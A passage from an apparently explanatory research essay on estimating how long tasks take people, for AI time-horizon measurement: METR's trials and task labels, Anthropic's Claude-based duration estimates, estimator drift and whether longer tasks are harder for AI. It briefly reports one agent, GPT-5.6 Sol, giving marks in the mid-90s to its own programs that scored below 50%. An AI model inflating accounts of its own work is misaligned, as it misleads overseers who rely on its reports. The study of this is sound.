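Errors in the time labels are the better-supported explanation for the gap, because Kwa and colleagues compared the labels with people's times and found an error in the direction that would help explain it. The example above shows that such an error could account for the whole gap, but not that it did. Timing contractors on a random sample of tasks from every band and recomputing the trend would show how much of the gap remains.

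### Estimates for the longest tasks

At first, METR's estimated durations had little influence on its results. If an agent fails every task longer than eight hours, its fitted success rate is already close to zero there, so labelling a failed task 12 hours or 24 hardly changes the results. The labels begin to affect the results when agents succeed at some of these longer tasks.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, could solve 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the durations of long tasks are more often "guesstimated". ErnestScribbler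 points out that METR's calculation treats every human duration as exactly known, which makes the interval somewhat too narrow.

METR then added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes them as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. The update also includes more open-ended tasks. In one, an AI system has to design a new evaluation, and METR's researchers judge its quality.

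Even experts find it hard to estimate how long a task like designing an evaluation would take. A researcher might produce some evaluation in a day, a usable one in two weeks and an excellent one in three months. The estimate depends on the quality the judges require, which they can't state as precisely as the pass mark of an automatic test. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. When a result is borderline, a small change in the judges' standard could turn a failure into a success, and it would also change how long a person would need.

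An expert can estimate a long task with a clear end point by dividing it into parts and adding up the estimates for each. Cotra argues that this becomes easier as tasks get longer. Nobody can sensibly split the debugging of one failing test among several people, but a month's project usually breaks down into pieces such as a checkout page and an inventory screen. Estimators have probably worked on pieces that size, even if they have never done a whole project like it.

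Adding up the parts has a bias of its own, however. Suppose a project has 20 parts and the expert puts each at one hour, the typical time. In reality each part is equally likely to take 15 minutes, one hour or four hours. The expert is right about the typical time, but the average is

$$\frac{0.25 + 1 + 4}{3} = 1.75 \text{ hours}$$

The project should therefore take about 35 hours, but the expert's total is 20. A part can finish at most an hour early but can run three hours over, so the overruns outweigh the savings. This would make experts underestimate long projects even if they were not optimistic. An expert who estimated the average time for each part would avoid the problem, but people who say "about an hour" probably mean the typical time.

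The total also leaves out the work of dividing the project and fitting the parts together. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that people could do the parts without seeing the whole might take two months.

### Developers' estimates of their own time

The estimates so far have been for other people's work. A trial METR ran in 2025 suggests that people can be badly wrong about how a tool affects the time a task takes, even when the work is their own.

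Becker, Rush and colleagues report the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 issues from those projects, and each issue took about two hours. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

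Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

The error matters for any estimate that relies on people's reports of time saved. Take an issue that would need 100 minutes without AI, and 119 with it. If one starts from the recorded 119 minutes and accepts the developer's belief that AI saved 20%, the time without AI comes out at

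$$\frac{119}{0.8} \approx 149 \text{ minutes}$$

which is about half as much again as the true figure. The time savings factor (149 divided by 119) would be 1.25 on the developer's account. The measured value is 0.84.

But the trial doesn't show that developers are bad at estimating how long unaided work takes. A reported saving of 20% compares two times, and either could be wrong. The developer may know that the issue took 119 minutes with AI but wrongly think it would have taken 149 without, which is an error in human-equivalent time. Or the developer may correctly estimate the human-equivalent time at 100 minutes but remember the work with AI as taking only 80, perhaps because waiting for a model feels less like work than typing does.

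The developers did forecast how long each issue would take without AI, before they knew whether they would be allowed to use it. Becker and colleagues used these forecasts to adjust for how hard each issue was, which improves precision only if the forecasts are at least somewhat informative. But the developers knew the code intimately and would do the work themselves, so their forecasts are weak evidence of how accurately an expert can estimate the time a contractor who has never seen the code would need.

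METR started a follow-up later in 2025, with newer AI models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the data suggest that these models speed developers up, unlike those in the first trial. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that the models reduced task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero.

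By then the design had stopped working well. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up and didn't want to do it without it. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest, but the developer withholds those five, the trial will show no effect.

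Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents for three hours and finishes three tasks might record three hours for each, or nine in total, though each task took only about an hour of their attention. Asking for the time spent on each task separately doesn't help much if the developer was switching between them every few minutes.

METR has since tried a design that avoids both problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which everyone works on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model. METR randomly assigns each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and allows eight hours of active human time. Participants can't withhold tasks because they don't choose them, and they don't have to guess how much time AI saved them. Those with Fable 5 needed about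 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, however, so the pilot doesn't measure how long the task takes without it.

METR has also explored using software to analyse transcripts of coding agents' work. This doesn't require volunteers willing to work without AI, but an AI model has to estimate how long the work would have taken a person.

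## Asking an AI model how long a person would take

Timing people or asking experts isn't practical for the millions of tasks people give AI systems, but an AI model can read a record of the work and estimate within seconds how long a person would take. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its method, including the prompts and a comparison with recorded working times.

### Anthropic's method

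Anthropic gave Claude the transcript of each of 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service. It asked how many hours a competent professional with the skills, background and tools for the job would take to do what the assistant did. Claude wrote two to five sentences of reasoning and then a single number, such as 0.5. In a second prompt, Anthropic asked how many minutes the user spent, which it needed to estimate time saved.

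The prompt doesn't set a standard of quality or ask Claude whether the assistant did the tasks properly. It also doesn't mention repeated work, so Claude has to decide whether a report that took three attempts counts once or three times.

Anthropic then matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and takes the median estimate for each task. Suppose five conversations about one task get estimates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 8 hours. The median is 0.5 hours and the mean is 2 hours. If the longest estimate were 80 hours, the mean would rise to more than 16 hours, but the median would stay the same.

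That is useful if the 80 hours is a mistake, but not if somebody did delegate two weeks of work, because the median can hide a growing number of very long tasks. Medians also don't correct an error that affects every estimate. If Claude's time estimates for all five conversations are twice the true values, the median will be twice the true median.

### Agreement between prompts

Anthropic first checked whether Claude's answers depend on how the question is worded. It wrote several versions of the prompt. For example, one described the person as an employee with appropriate skills and another as a skilled professional. It ran each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The logarithms of the estimates had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

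These figures show that Claude's estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. If Claude estimated that every task took three times its true length, it would make the same error under both wordings and the correlation would be 1. The same is true if it consistently overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Doubling every estimate under one wording would also leave the correlation unchanged, so even a perfect correlation doesn't show that the two wordings produce the same estimates.

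The wordings also described much the same person, so the answers should be similar. A harder test would be to ask the model about two people who should take very different amounts of time, such as METR's maintainers and contractors. If it gave similar estimates for both, it would not be accounting for context.

### The comparison with JIRA tickets

The second check used tickets from JIRA, the project tracker, where each ticket covers one task. For some open-source projects, the tickets include both the developer's estimate and the time the work took. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 such tickets and compared both its estimates and the developers' with the recorded times.

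| Estimator | Rank correlation | Log-scale correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten worked examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation depends only on how well the estimates order the tickets. The log-scale correlation also depends on the spacing between them, so correctly estimating that one ticket will take 50 times as long as another raises it more than correctly ordering two similar tickets.

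Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly less informative than the developers' own. The rank correlations support this, but on the log scale the gap is large. The developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in the logarithm of recorded times, and Claude's account for about 21% (these shares are the squared log-scale correlations).

Some of the developers' lead may come from their estimates influencing the times they logged, rather than from better judgement. A developer who estimated four hours might stop polishing after four hours, or log four hours without having tracked the time. Either would make the estimates look more accurate than they were. This is only a possibility, since Anthropic doesn't report how often it happened.

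The ten worked examples, each a task with its true duration, made little difference to the correlations. With 1,000 tickets, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. However, a model can learn from examples mainly how long tickets in these projects usually take, such as two hours rather than six. That improvement would not show up in either correlation, because neither changes when every estimate shrinks by the same factor.

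The check also tested a different procedure from the one Anthropic uses on conversations. The JIRA prompt doesn't describe a worker, and it tells Claude to give only a number. Claude forecasts the time from a short ticket, whereas in the main study it reads a transcript of work already attempted. The main method may well do better. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, reused the conversation prompts with small changes and kept the written reasoning for time estimates because it substantially improved performance. But a transcript contains misleading cues that a ticket doesn't, such as the length of the assistant's answers, so the JIRA result can't be assumed to hold for conversations.

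A result for software tickets also can't show that the estimates are accurate for the rest of the sample. By Claude's estimates, the average legal task in the conversations would take a person 1.8 hours and the average management task two hours. Anthropic had no recorded times for either kind of work, and it lists the lack of real-world validation as a limitation of the study.

### How missing context compresses the estimates

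A ticket might say only that uploads fail for large files. The cause might be a wrong setting, which takes ten minutes to fix, or a flaw in how the program stores data, which takes three days. A developer on the project may know which is more likely, but Claude has only the ticket. Its best guess is somewhere between ten minutes and three days, so its estimates should vary less from ticket to ticket than the developer's.

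One can work out how strong the compression should be. Let $T$ be the true duration and $\hat T$ the estimate of someone who makes the best possible use of limited information. Their errors are then unrelated to their estimates, and the slope of the estimates against the true durations, both as logarithms, is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\log \hat T,\ \log T)}{\operatorname{Var}(\log T)} = r^2$$

where $r$ is the log-scale correlation. Take two groups of tickets, one that really takes 15 minutes and one that really takes 16 hours, a 64-fold difference. With the developers' correlation of 0.67, the ideal estimates for the two groups would differ on average by a factor of $64^{0.45}$, or about 6.5. With Claude's 0.46 they would differ by a factor of only 2.4.

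Claude isn't an ideal estimator, so its real slope may differ, but the direction matches what Anthropic found. Claude's estimates were too long overall and much more compressed than the developers', too long for short tickets and too short for long ones.

Whether compression distorts a comparison depends on how the groups are chosen. If tasks are grouped by an ideal estimator's estimates, the true lengths of the eight-hour group will average eight times those of the one-hour group, so compression does no harm. But a comparison of two occupations, or two types of request, will leave out any difference in length that the estimator fails to detect.

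Anthropic's figures for occupations are of this kind. Claude puts legal tasks at 1.8 hours and food preparation tasks, such as planning a menu, at about half an hour, a 3.6-fold difference. If its estimates grow only with the square root of the true time, the real difference is about 13-fold. Anthropic accepts that the real gaps between tasks may be wider than it reports. The square root is only an illustration, and nobody can work out the right correction for legal work without recorded times for it.

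The prompt for conversations makes the problem harder in one respect, because it tells Claude to imagine a professional who has all the relevant background, while Claude has only the transcript. If a user asks for changes to a contract, for example, Claude has to guess how long they would take the lawyer who drafted it, who may know at once which clauses depend on each other.

### Other comparisons

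METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of agent work, which are closer to what developers now want to measure. The transcripts came from seven of METR's technical staff, who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised what the agent did but left the code changes intact. OpenAI's GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would need to produce the successful output.

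METR checked the model's estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and a fifth estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with a log-scale correlation of 0.83. In most cases the model's estimate was longer.

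METR notes that 0.83 is higher than either correlation from the JIRA check, but that figure measures a model's agreement with people who were also estimating, while Claude's 0.46 measures its agreement with recorded times. If the people and the model both take a long transcript as a sign of hard work, their estimates can agree and still be wrong.

*Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, points out that researchers have far more human estimates than recorded times. Some papers therefore train models on human estimates and score them by how well they match other human estimates. A model could do very well on such a test just by learning people's estimating habits, such as a preference for round numbers.

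In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how long an expert would take on two sets of technical tasks. The prompts included example tasks with durations across the expected range. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug fixes described earlier, the estimates fell in too narrow a range and distinguished poorly between the longer time bands. On Cybench, a collection of problems from computer security contests, the models ranked the tasks by length roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

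Both results count less against the model's estimates than they first seem to. The SWE-bench time bands are themselves expert estimates, and Kwa and colleagues found them too short compared with the times METR's contractors took, especially for the easiest tasks. Estimates that matched the contractors' times would therefore look compressed against those bands. For Cybench, the recorded time is that of the first team to solve the problem. Most experts are slower, so an accurate estimate of a typical expert's time should be longer than the recorded time.

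Liu and colleagues propose a different method, which infers a task's human duration from which AI systems solve it. On Cybench, 92.3% of its estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded time, a higher share than for either model's direct estimates. But the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, so its durations can't serve as evidence for that claim.

Another indirect check is whether model estimates reproduce a known trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used them to calculate time horizons on a different benchmark and found a doubling time of about five months, compared with about seven in METR's main result. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but the WeirdML trend covers a shorter period and different tasks, and the doubling time would be the same even if every estimate were wrong by the same factor.

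Finance offers a better chance to test AI models' time estimates outside software. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, analysts did the tasks and recorded their times. A finance professional had estimated that the tasks would take 8 to 16 hours, averaging 12.5. The analysts took 6.5 to 35 hours, averaging more than 18.

The professional's estimates were about 31% too short on average, partly because following a set marking scheme slowed the analysts down. But one financial model of a loan took them only 6.5 to 7.5 hours because they had just built a similar model for a company buyout. An AI model given only the task description would have no information about that practice. Testing an AI model on the same descriptions could show whether its estimates are more accurate than the professional's, and whether its errors resemble those it makes on software tasks.

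### A person's time and the model's own

A model asked how long a person would take might instead report how long it expects to take itself, or give a typical duration whoever the question is about. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this in a preliminary study with two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 4,100 separate sessions, a model was given a description of a task and asked how long the task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

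The answers depended on whose time the question was about. Fable's estimates for a person were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both models gave slightly shorter estimates for themselves than for other frontier agents. Rewording the question had much less effect. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by 7% to 11%, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%.

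The gap also depended on the task. The models estimated that they would be no faster than a person on short tasks, about ten times faster on long ones, and slower on tasks that involve operating a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard.

The most extreme case was a reimplementation of LuaJIT, a fast engine for running programs in the Lua language. Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. Sol estimated 240 and 250,000. At 2,000 working hours a year, 240,000 minutes is two years of full-time work.

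Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the models to explain their estimates. When asked how long a person would take, the models sometimes named the individual who had first done the work. When asked about themselves, they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents.

This suggests that some estimates for people draw on the history of well-known projects, which would help explain why the two LuaJIT figures are so close. It is also a reason to be careful with them, since the original author had to design the program, while someone reimplementing it has a working version to copy. But the explanations are only suggestive, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it arrived at the number.

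The three- and fourfold ratios show that the models distinguish people from agents, but not that they distinguish one kind of person from another. Neither wording specified whether the person already knew the code. The ratios also aren't evidence that the human estimates are right, because nobody timed people on these tasks.

How well models predict their own running time is a separate question. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to predict how many seconds they would need for short tasks, then timed them. The median estimate was about six times too long for GPT-5 and nearly four times too long for GPT-4o. The models often predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds.

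A model that overestimates its own running time could still estimate people's times well. Its running time depends on its hardware and on how many other users that hardware is serving, and the prompt contains neither fact. But the text that models learn from often mentions how long things take people.

Getting better at predicting its own running time doesn't guarantee that a model will get better at estimating human time. In the main AgentTime study, three newer setups predicted their own running time on 222 tasks. Their forecasts were usually too long, typically by a factor of 1.3 to 3, but showed little compression, with slopes between 0.89 and 1.12. In an earlier study, older models answered roughly an hour and a half for almost everything, with slopes of about 0.2. The two studies also used different tasks, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. These slopes apply only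 to running time and aren't a sound basis for correcting estimates of human time.

### Errors the checks could miss

A model might judge effort by the length of the output. Suppose two agents write the same 40-line fix, one with a one-line comment and the other with three pages of explanation. A person would need the same time to produce either fix. An estimator that gave the second one more hours would report longer tasks whenever agents wrote longer explanations, even if the tasks stayed the same. The JIRA check couldn't detect this, because the tickets contained no output.

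This bias is plausible for estimates of human time, but none of these studies has demonstrated it. METR found that the number of lines of code one staff member committed in a day accounted for about 46% of the variation in the estimated time for that day's work. But more code usually takes longer to write, so a good estimator would show a correlation too. Both METR and Epoch AI tell their models to judge the difficulty of a change and not only its size.

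Giving the estimator a long and a short account of the same finished work could show whether length alone changes its estimate. It would also help to compare the model's estimates with a crude measure such as word count. If word count predicted people's recorded times equally well, there would be little reason to pay for the model. In a preliminary study of running time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of events in a transcript predicted how long Claude Code had run slightly better than the agent's own report did, with a correlation of 0.91 for the event count and 0.86 for the report.

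The explanations that named a program's original author are some evidence that models also repeat durations from their training text. How often they do this on ordinary work, which has no famous history, is less clear. If they do, their estimates could repeat human errors, since much of what people write about durations consists of plans and guesses. The tickets in the JIRA check came from open-source projects, so Claude may have seen some of them in training, along with the recorded times. The check would then overstate its accuracy on private conversations. Anthropic reports nothing that would confirm or rule this out.

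Estimators can also give credit for work that failed or that a person would never have done. METR told its model to give zero minutes to failed and abandoned work, to bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed, and to setting up the agent. The model still tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaining, although some of those users had presumably given up. It also assessed each session separately, so if a user threw away the morning's work and had the agent start again in the afternoon, the model could count both attempts.

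Anthropic's published prompt has no such rule. Appel and colleagues report that Claude rated only 67% of a later sample of Claude.ai conversations as successful. The average human time for all conversations therefore includes many in which Claude judged that the user didn't get what they wanted.

In Anthropic's study, the same model family does the work and estimates how long it would take a person, which could add errors. A model that wrongly thinks it solved a problem might estimate that the solution would have taken a person hours. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to grade programs the agents had just written, GPT-5.6 Sol gave marks in the mid-90s to several that scored below 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually marked itself too low.

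Those were scores for quality, however, and it is only plausible that the same thing happens with durations. One could test this by having several models estimate how long a person would take to do the work of several agents, then checking whether each model gives longer times to agents from its own family than the other models do. Epoch AI reduces the risk by taking the median of estimates from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so no single developer's model determines the result.

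### Estimator drift

Developers replace their models every few months, and an organisation that tracks task durations over time will usually want to estimate them with the latest one. Estimator drift occurs when a change to the estimating model or its prompt changes the durations assigned to the same tasks. It can make tasks seem to be getting longer when they aren't.

Epoch AI's time estimates depended on which model made them. The three models it used agreed closely on which code changes would take longer, with log-scale correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Letting the models reason at length changed the median estimate by only about 10% in a test on 20 changes, and giving them the full code and tools for reading files typically made no further difference.

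A difference of a factor of 2.5 matters especially when the published figure is the share of tasks above a fixed length. With an eight-hour threshold, like the one Johnston and colleagues used for Codex requests, a task that one model estimates at four hours and another at ten would count only under the second estimate. An organisation that switched from the first model to the second would therefore count more day-long tasks even if users had asked for the same things.

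These differences are between models from different developers. Successive models from one developer may be more alike, though Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's estimates matched the JIRA times better than those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Appel and colleagues switched from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 for classifying conversations and say that such changes tend to have modest effects. It is not known whether drift has distorted any published trend in task durations.

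A change of method can also look like growth. Appel and colleagues put the average human time for a Claude.ai conversation at 3.1 hours, compared with 1.4 hours in Anthropic's earlier study. Users' tasks almost certainly hadn't doubled in length, and the gap isn't evidence of drift either, because the studies used different samples and methods. The later one averaged about a million conversations directly, while the earlier one started from the median for each occupational task, which gives less weight to very long conversations.

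Comparisons over time are becoming routine. Anthropic (2026) applied the January framework to conversations from February 2026 to see how usage had changed. In a June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier and changed other parts of its method. Readers comparing durations across such editions need to know how much of any change comes from the estimator.

The direct way to find out is to keep a fixed archive of tasks and have every new estimator estimate all of them again. The archive should hold exactly what the first estimator received, including the transcripts and any summaries. With $n$ tasks in it, the average shift in level is

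$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\hat t_i^{\text{ new}}}{\hat t_i^{\text{ old}}}\right)^{1/n}$$

where $\hat t_i^{\text{ old}}$ and $\hat t_i^{\text{ new}}$ are the two estimates for task $i$. Suppose the old estimator put last year's requests at 60 minutes on average (again using the geometric mean) and the new one puts this year's at 90. If the new estimator also gives archived tasks durations 1.25 times as long, then only a factor of

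$$\frac{90/60}{1.25} = 1.2$$

comes from the requests themselves. The apparent increase of 50% becomes 20%.

A few hundred tasks would be enough to measure the average shift. If the new and old estimates of a single task typically differ by a factor of two, an archive of 400 tasks would determine $R$ to within about 7%. Running each estimator twice on the same tasks would also be useful, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

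One average isn't enough, though, because a new model may also compress its estimates less. It might give the same estimates as the old model for ten-minute tasks but 50% longer ones for day-long tasks. An archive of mostly short tasks would give a ratio close to 1, even as the share of requests estimated at over eight hours rose sharply. The archive therefore needs plenty of long tasks, and $R$ should be calculated separately for each range of durations.

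An archive also becomes dated. Transcripts from 2025 come from weaker agents and shorter sessions, and a new estimator might treat them differently from a 2027 transcript of 30 agents working in parallel. Running the old and new estimators side by side on a fresh sample before switching can guard against this, provided the old model is still available. A company also can't keep users' conversations indefinitely without their permission. The 1,800 conversations that users agreed to share with Anthropic, or public code changes like Epoch AI's, would be a reasonable start.

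The test measures how estimates differ between estimators, not which estimator is more accurate. Measuring accuracy requires recorded human times for some of the archived tasks. METR's timed tasks could provide these for software work of up to a few hours, and the finance analysts' records could provide them for longer work in another field. The times would have to stay private, because a model that had learned them in training would seem to have become a better estimator.

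## Whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI

Even if human task times are measured perfectly, using them to judge an AI system requires a second premise, that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that this holds on METR's software tasks, where AI success rates fall as human times rise. Whether it holds elsewhere depends largely on why the tasks take people so long.

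### Why a task takes a person a long time

Some tasks are long because they have many steps. Moving a company's website to a new server might involve 40 small jobs, such as copying the database and renewing the security certificate, none of which would trouble a competent administrator. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It completes the whole move with probability

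$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

and an 80-step move with probability 0.20. Its success rate drops to 50% at about 34 steps, so if each step takes a person five minutes, its time horizon is just under three hours. Halving the error rate to 1% doubles the horizon. For tasks like these, duration is a good guide to difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justified the whole approach on these grounds, since agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

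Other tasks take people a long time because one step is hard. A mathematician may spend three hours looking for the idea behind a proof and ten minutes writing the proof down. An AI system that has learned a similar proof might produce this one immediately, while another system might fail no matter how many times it tries. Duration predicts success on these tasks only if the same ideas are hard for people and AI systems.

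A task can also take a long time because people read and type slowly. Someone searching 600 pages of contracts for every clause about late delivery may need two days, most of it for reading. An AI system can read the same pages in minutes, so the two days are very weak evidence of how hard the task is for AI.

Most real tasks combine these, and METR's results suggest that the number of steps isn't the whole explanation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes, as the philosopher Toby Ord has, that if success depends on getting through more and more steps, it should fall exponentially with length. A system that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of four-hour ones. Its 80% horizon would then be

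$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

of its 50% horizon, or about three times shorter. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter.

An AI system's repeated attempts at the same task also have the same outcome more often than the task's duration would predict. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system tried one of METR's tasks several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the system and the task's duration. Two tasks that take people equally long can therefore differ a lot in difficulty for the same AI system.

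### A flat stretch in METR's tasks

METR's formula for the time horizon assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks, using the results of 26 AI systems. Their main model is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ij}) = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + e_i$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that system $j$ solves task $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability, $\theta_i$ is the task's difficulty for AI and $t_i$ is its human time. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty, and $e_i$ allows a task to be harder or easier than its duration suggests. (The full model also allows for repeated attempts agreeing, and for related tasks being hard or easy together.)

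The approach comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. A question counts as hard if even strong students tend to get it wrong, and likewise a task counts as hard if even strong AI systems tend to fail it, however long it takes people. METR's formula in effect makes $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that the curve never fall as human time rises.

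The curve they found is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one.

So a tenfold rise in the time horizon can represent very different amounts of progress. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty on the straight parts of the curve and a tenth of a unit on the flat part. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so a system whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes, along the flat part, improves by 0.33 units, while one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours improves by 3.3. If a system used to solve a task half the time, then with $\beta = 0.6$ the smaller improvement raises its success rate to 55% and the larger one raises it to 88%. The unit sizes are invented, but Nguyen and Fithian draw the same conclusion from the real curve.

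The evidence for the flat stretch is fairly good. When Nguyen and Fithian held back groups of tasks and predicted the results, their model did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual systems the difference was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The two models gave nearly the same answers for the strongest systems. The flat stretch therefore mainly affects the interpretation of METR's chart for those older systems, some of which had much longer horizons with little extra ability.

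The overhead in METR's timings of short tasks may explain why the curve is flat for those tasks. If one task took six minutes and another took 12 mainly because its instructions were longer, there is little reason to expect the second to be harder for an AI system. METR could check this by subtracting the overhead from its recordings and fitting the curve again.

METR's tasks only go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume the line stays straight beyond that. If it flattened again between two days and two weeks, a modest improvement could extend a system's horizon across the whole interval. If it steepened, real progress would hardly extend the horizon.

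### Other kinds of task

In July 2025, METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks in other areas. For each, it estimated how strongly success depended on how long the tasks take people, and it treated the time horizon as meaningless if doubling a task's length typically multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own tasks, the factor was about 1.8.

The best systems of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Poor tools may be part of the reason. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the screen-based benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking the right button takes a person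 about a second, so the time a task takes people doesn't reflect how hard the clicking is for an AI system.

Video length had little effect on AI success in benchmarks that ask questions about a video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR then ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Success fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the confidence interval included zero.

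METR's explanation is that a question about a long video may require no more steps than one about a short video. Either might ask what colour coat a character wears in two scenes. But a video's length doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer, because they can skip through an hour of film to the right scene. METR found no timings of people answering these questions. The result is therefore a good reason not to use video length in place of human time, but only weak evidence about whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

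The success of OpenAI's o1 on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not correlate significantly with what the jobs paid. Clients presumably pay more for jobs that take longer, but they also pay more for urgent jobs, and some overpay.

### Ordinary work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested the premise on a much broader range of work. They used GPT-4 to select 6,648 job tasks from the O\*NET catalogue on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They prepared up to two specific examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 language models.

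People with experience of the job then estimated how long the task takes a person, and the same people graded the models' answers from 1 to 9. A grade of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

Models got a grade of 7 or more 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. The success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. The fitted curve gives 68% for ten-minute tasks and 57% for eight-hour ones. In about half of the 22 job families, including legal work, duration had no statistically detectable relationship with success.

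When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data the same way, the slope was four times as steep. Leaving out METR's very short tasks hardly changed the slope. Errors in the workers' durations would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference in slope. METR's estimate of the noise in expert judgements implies a median error of about a factor of two.

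Subject matter doesn't explain the gap either. METR's tasks are mostly about software, but the curve for computing and mathematical jobs was nearly as shallow as the overall one (a slope of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for all jobs and 1.08 for METR's tasks).

The format of the survey is a more likely explanation. Mertens and colleagues had to put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of at most 700 words. The models couldn't open files or consult anyone. A systems analyst might spend a week choosing a new database for a company, mostly interviewing staff and testing products, and then write a one-page recommendation. In the survey, the model would get the findings and only have to write the page. If the worker still reports a week, that time includes a lot of work the model never had to do.

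Having the same person estimate a task's duration and grade the answer could also flatten the curve. Someone who doesn't know the job well might overestimate how long the task takes and grade the answer too generously. Having one group of workers estimate the times and another grade the answers would show whether this matters.

### Why a shallow curve makes the horizon unstable

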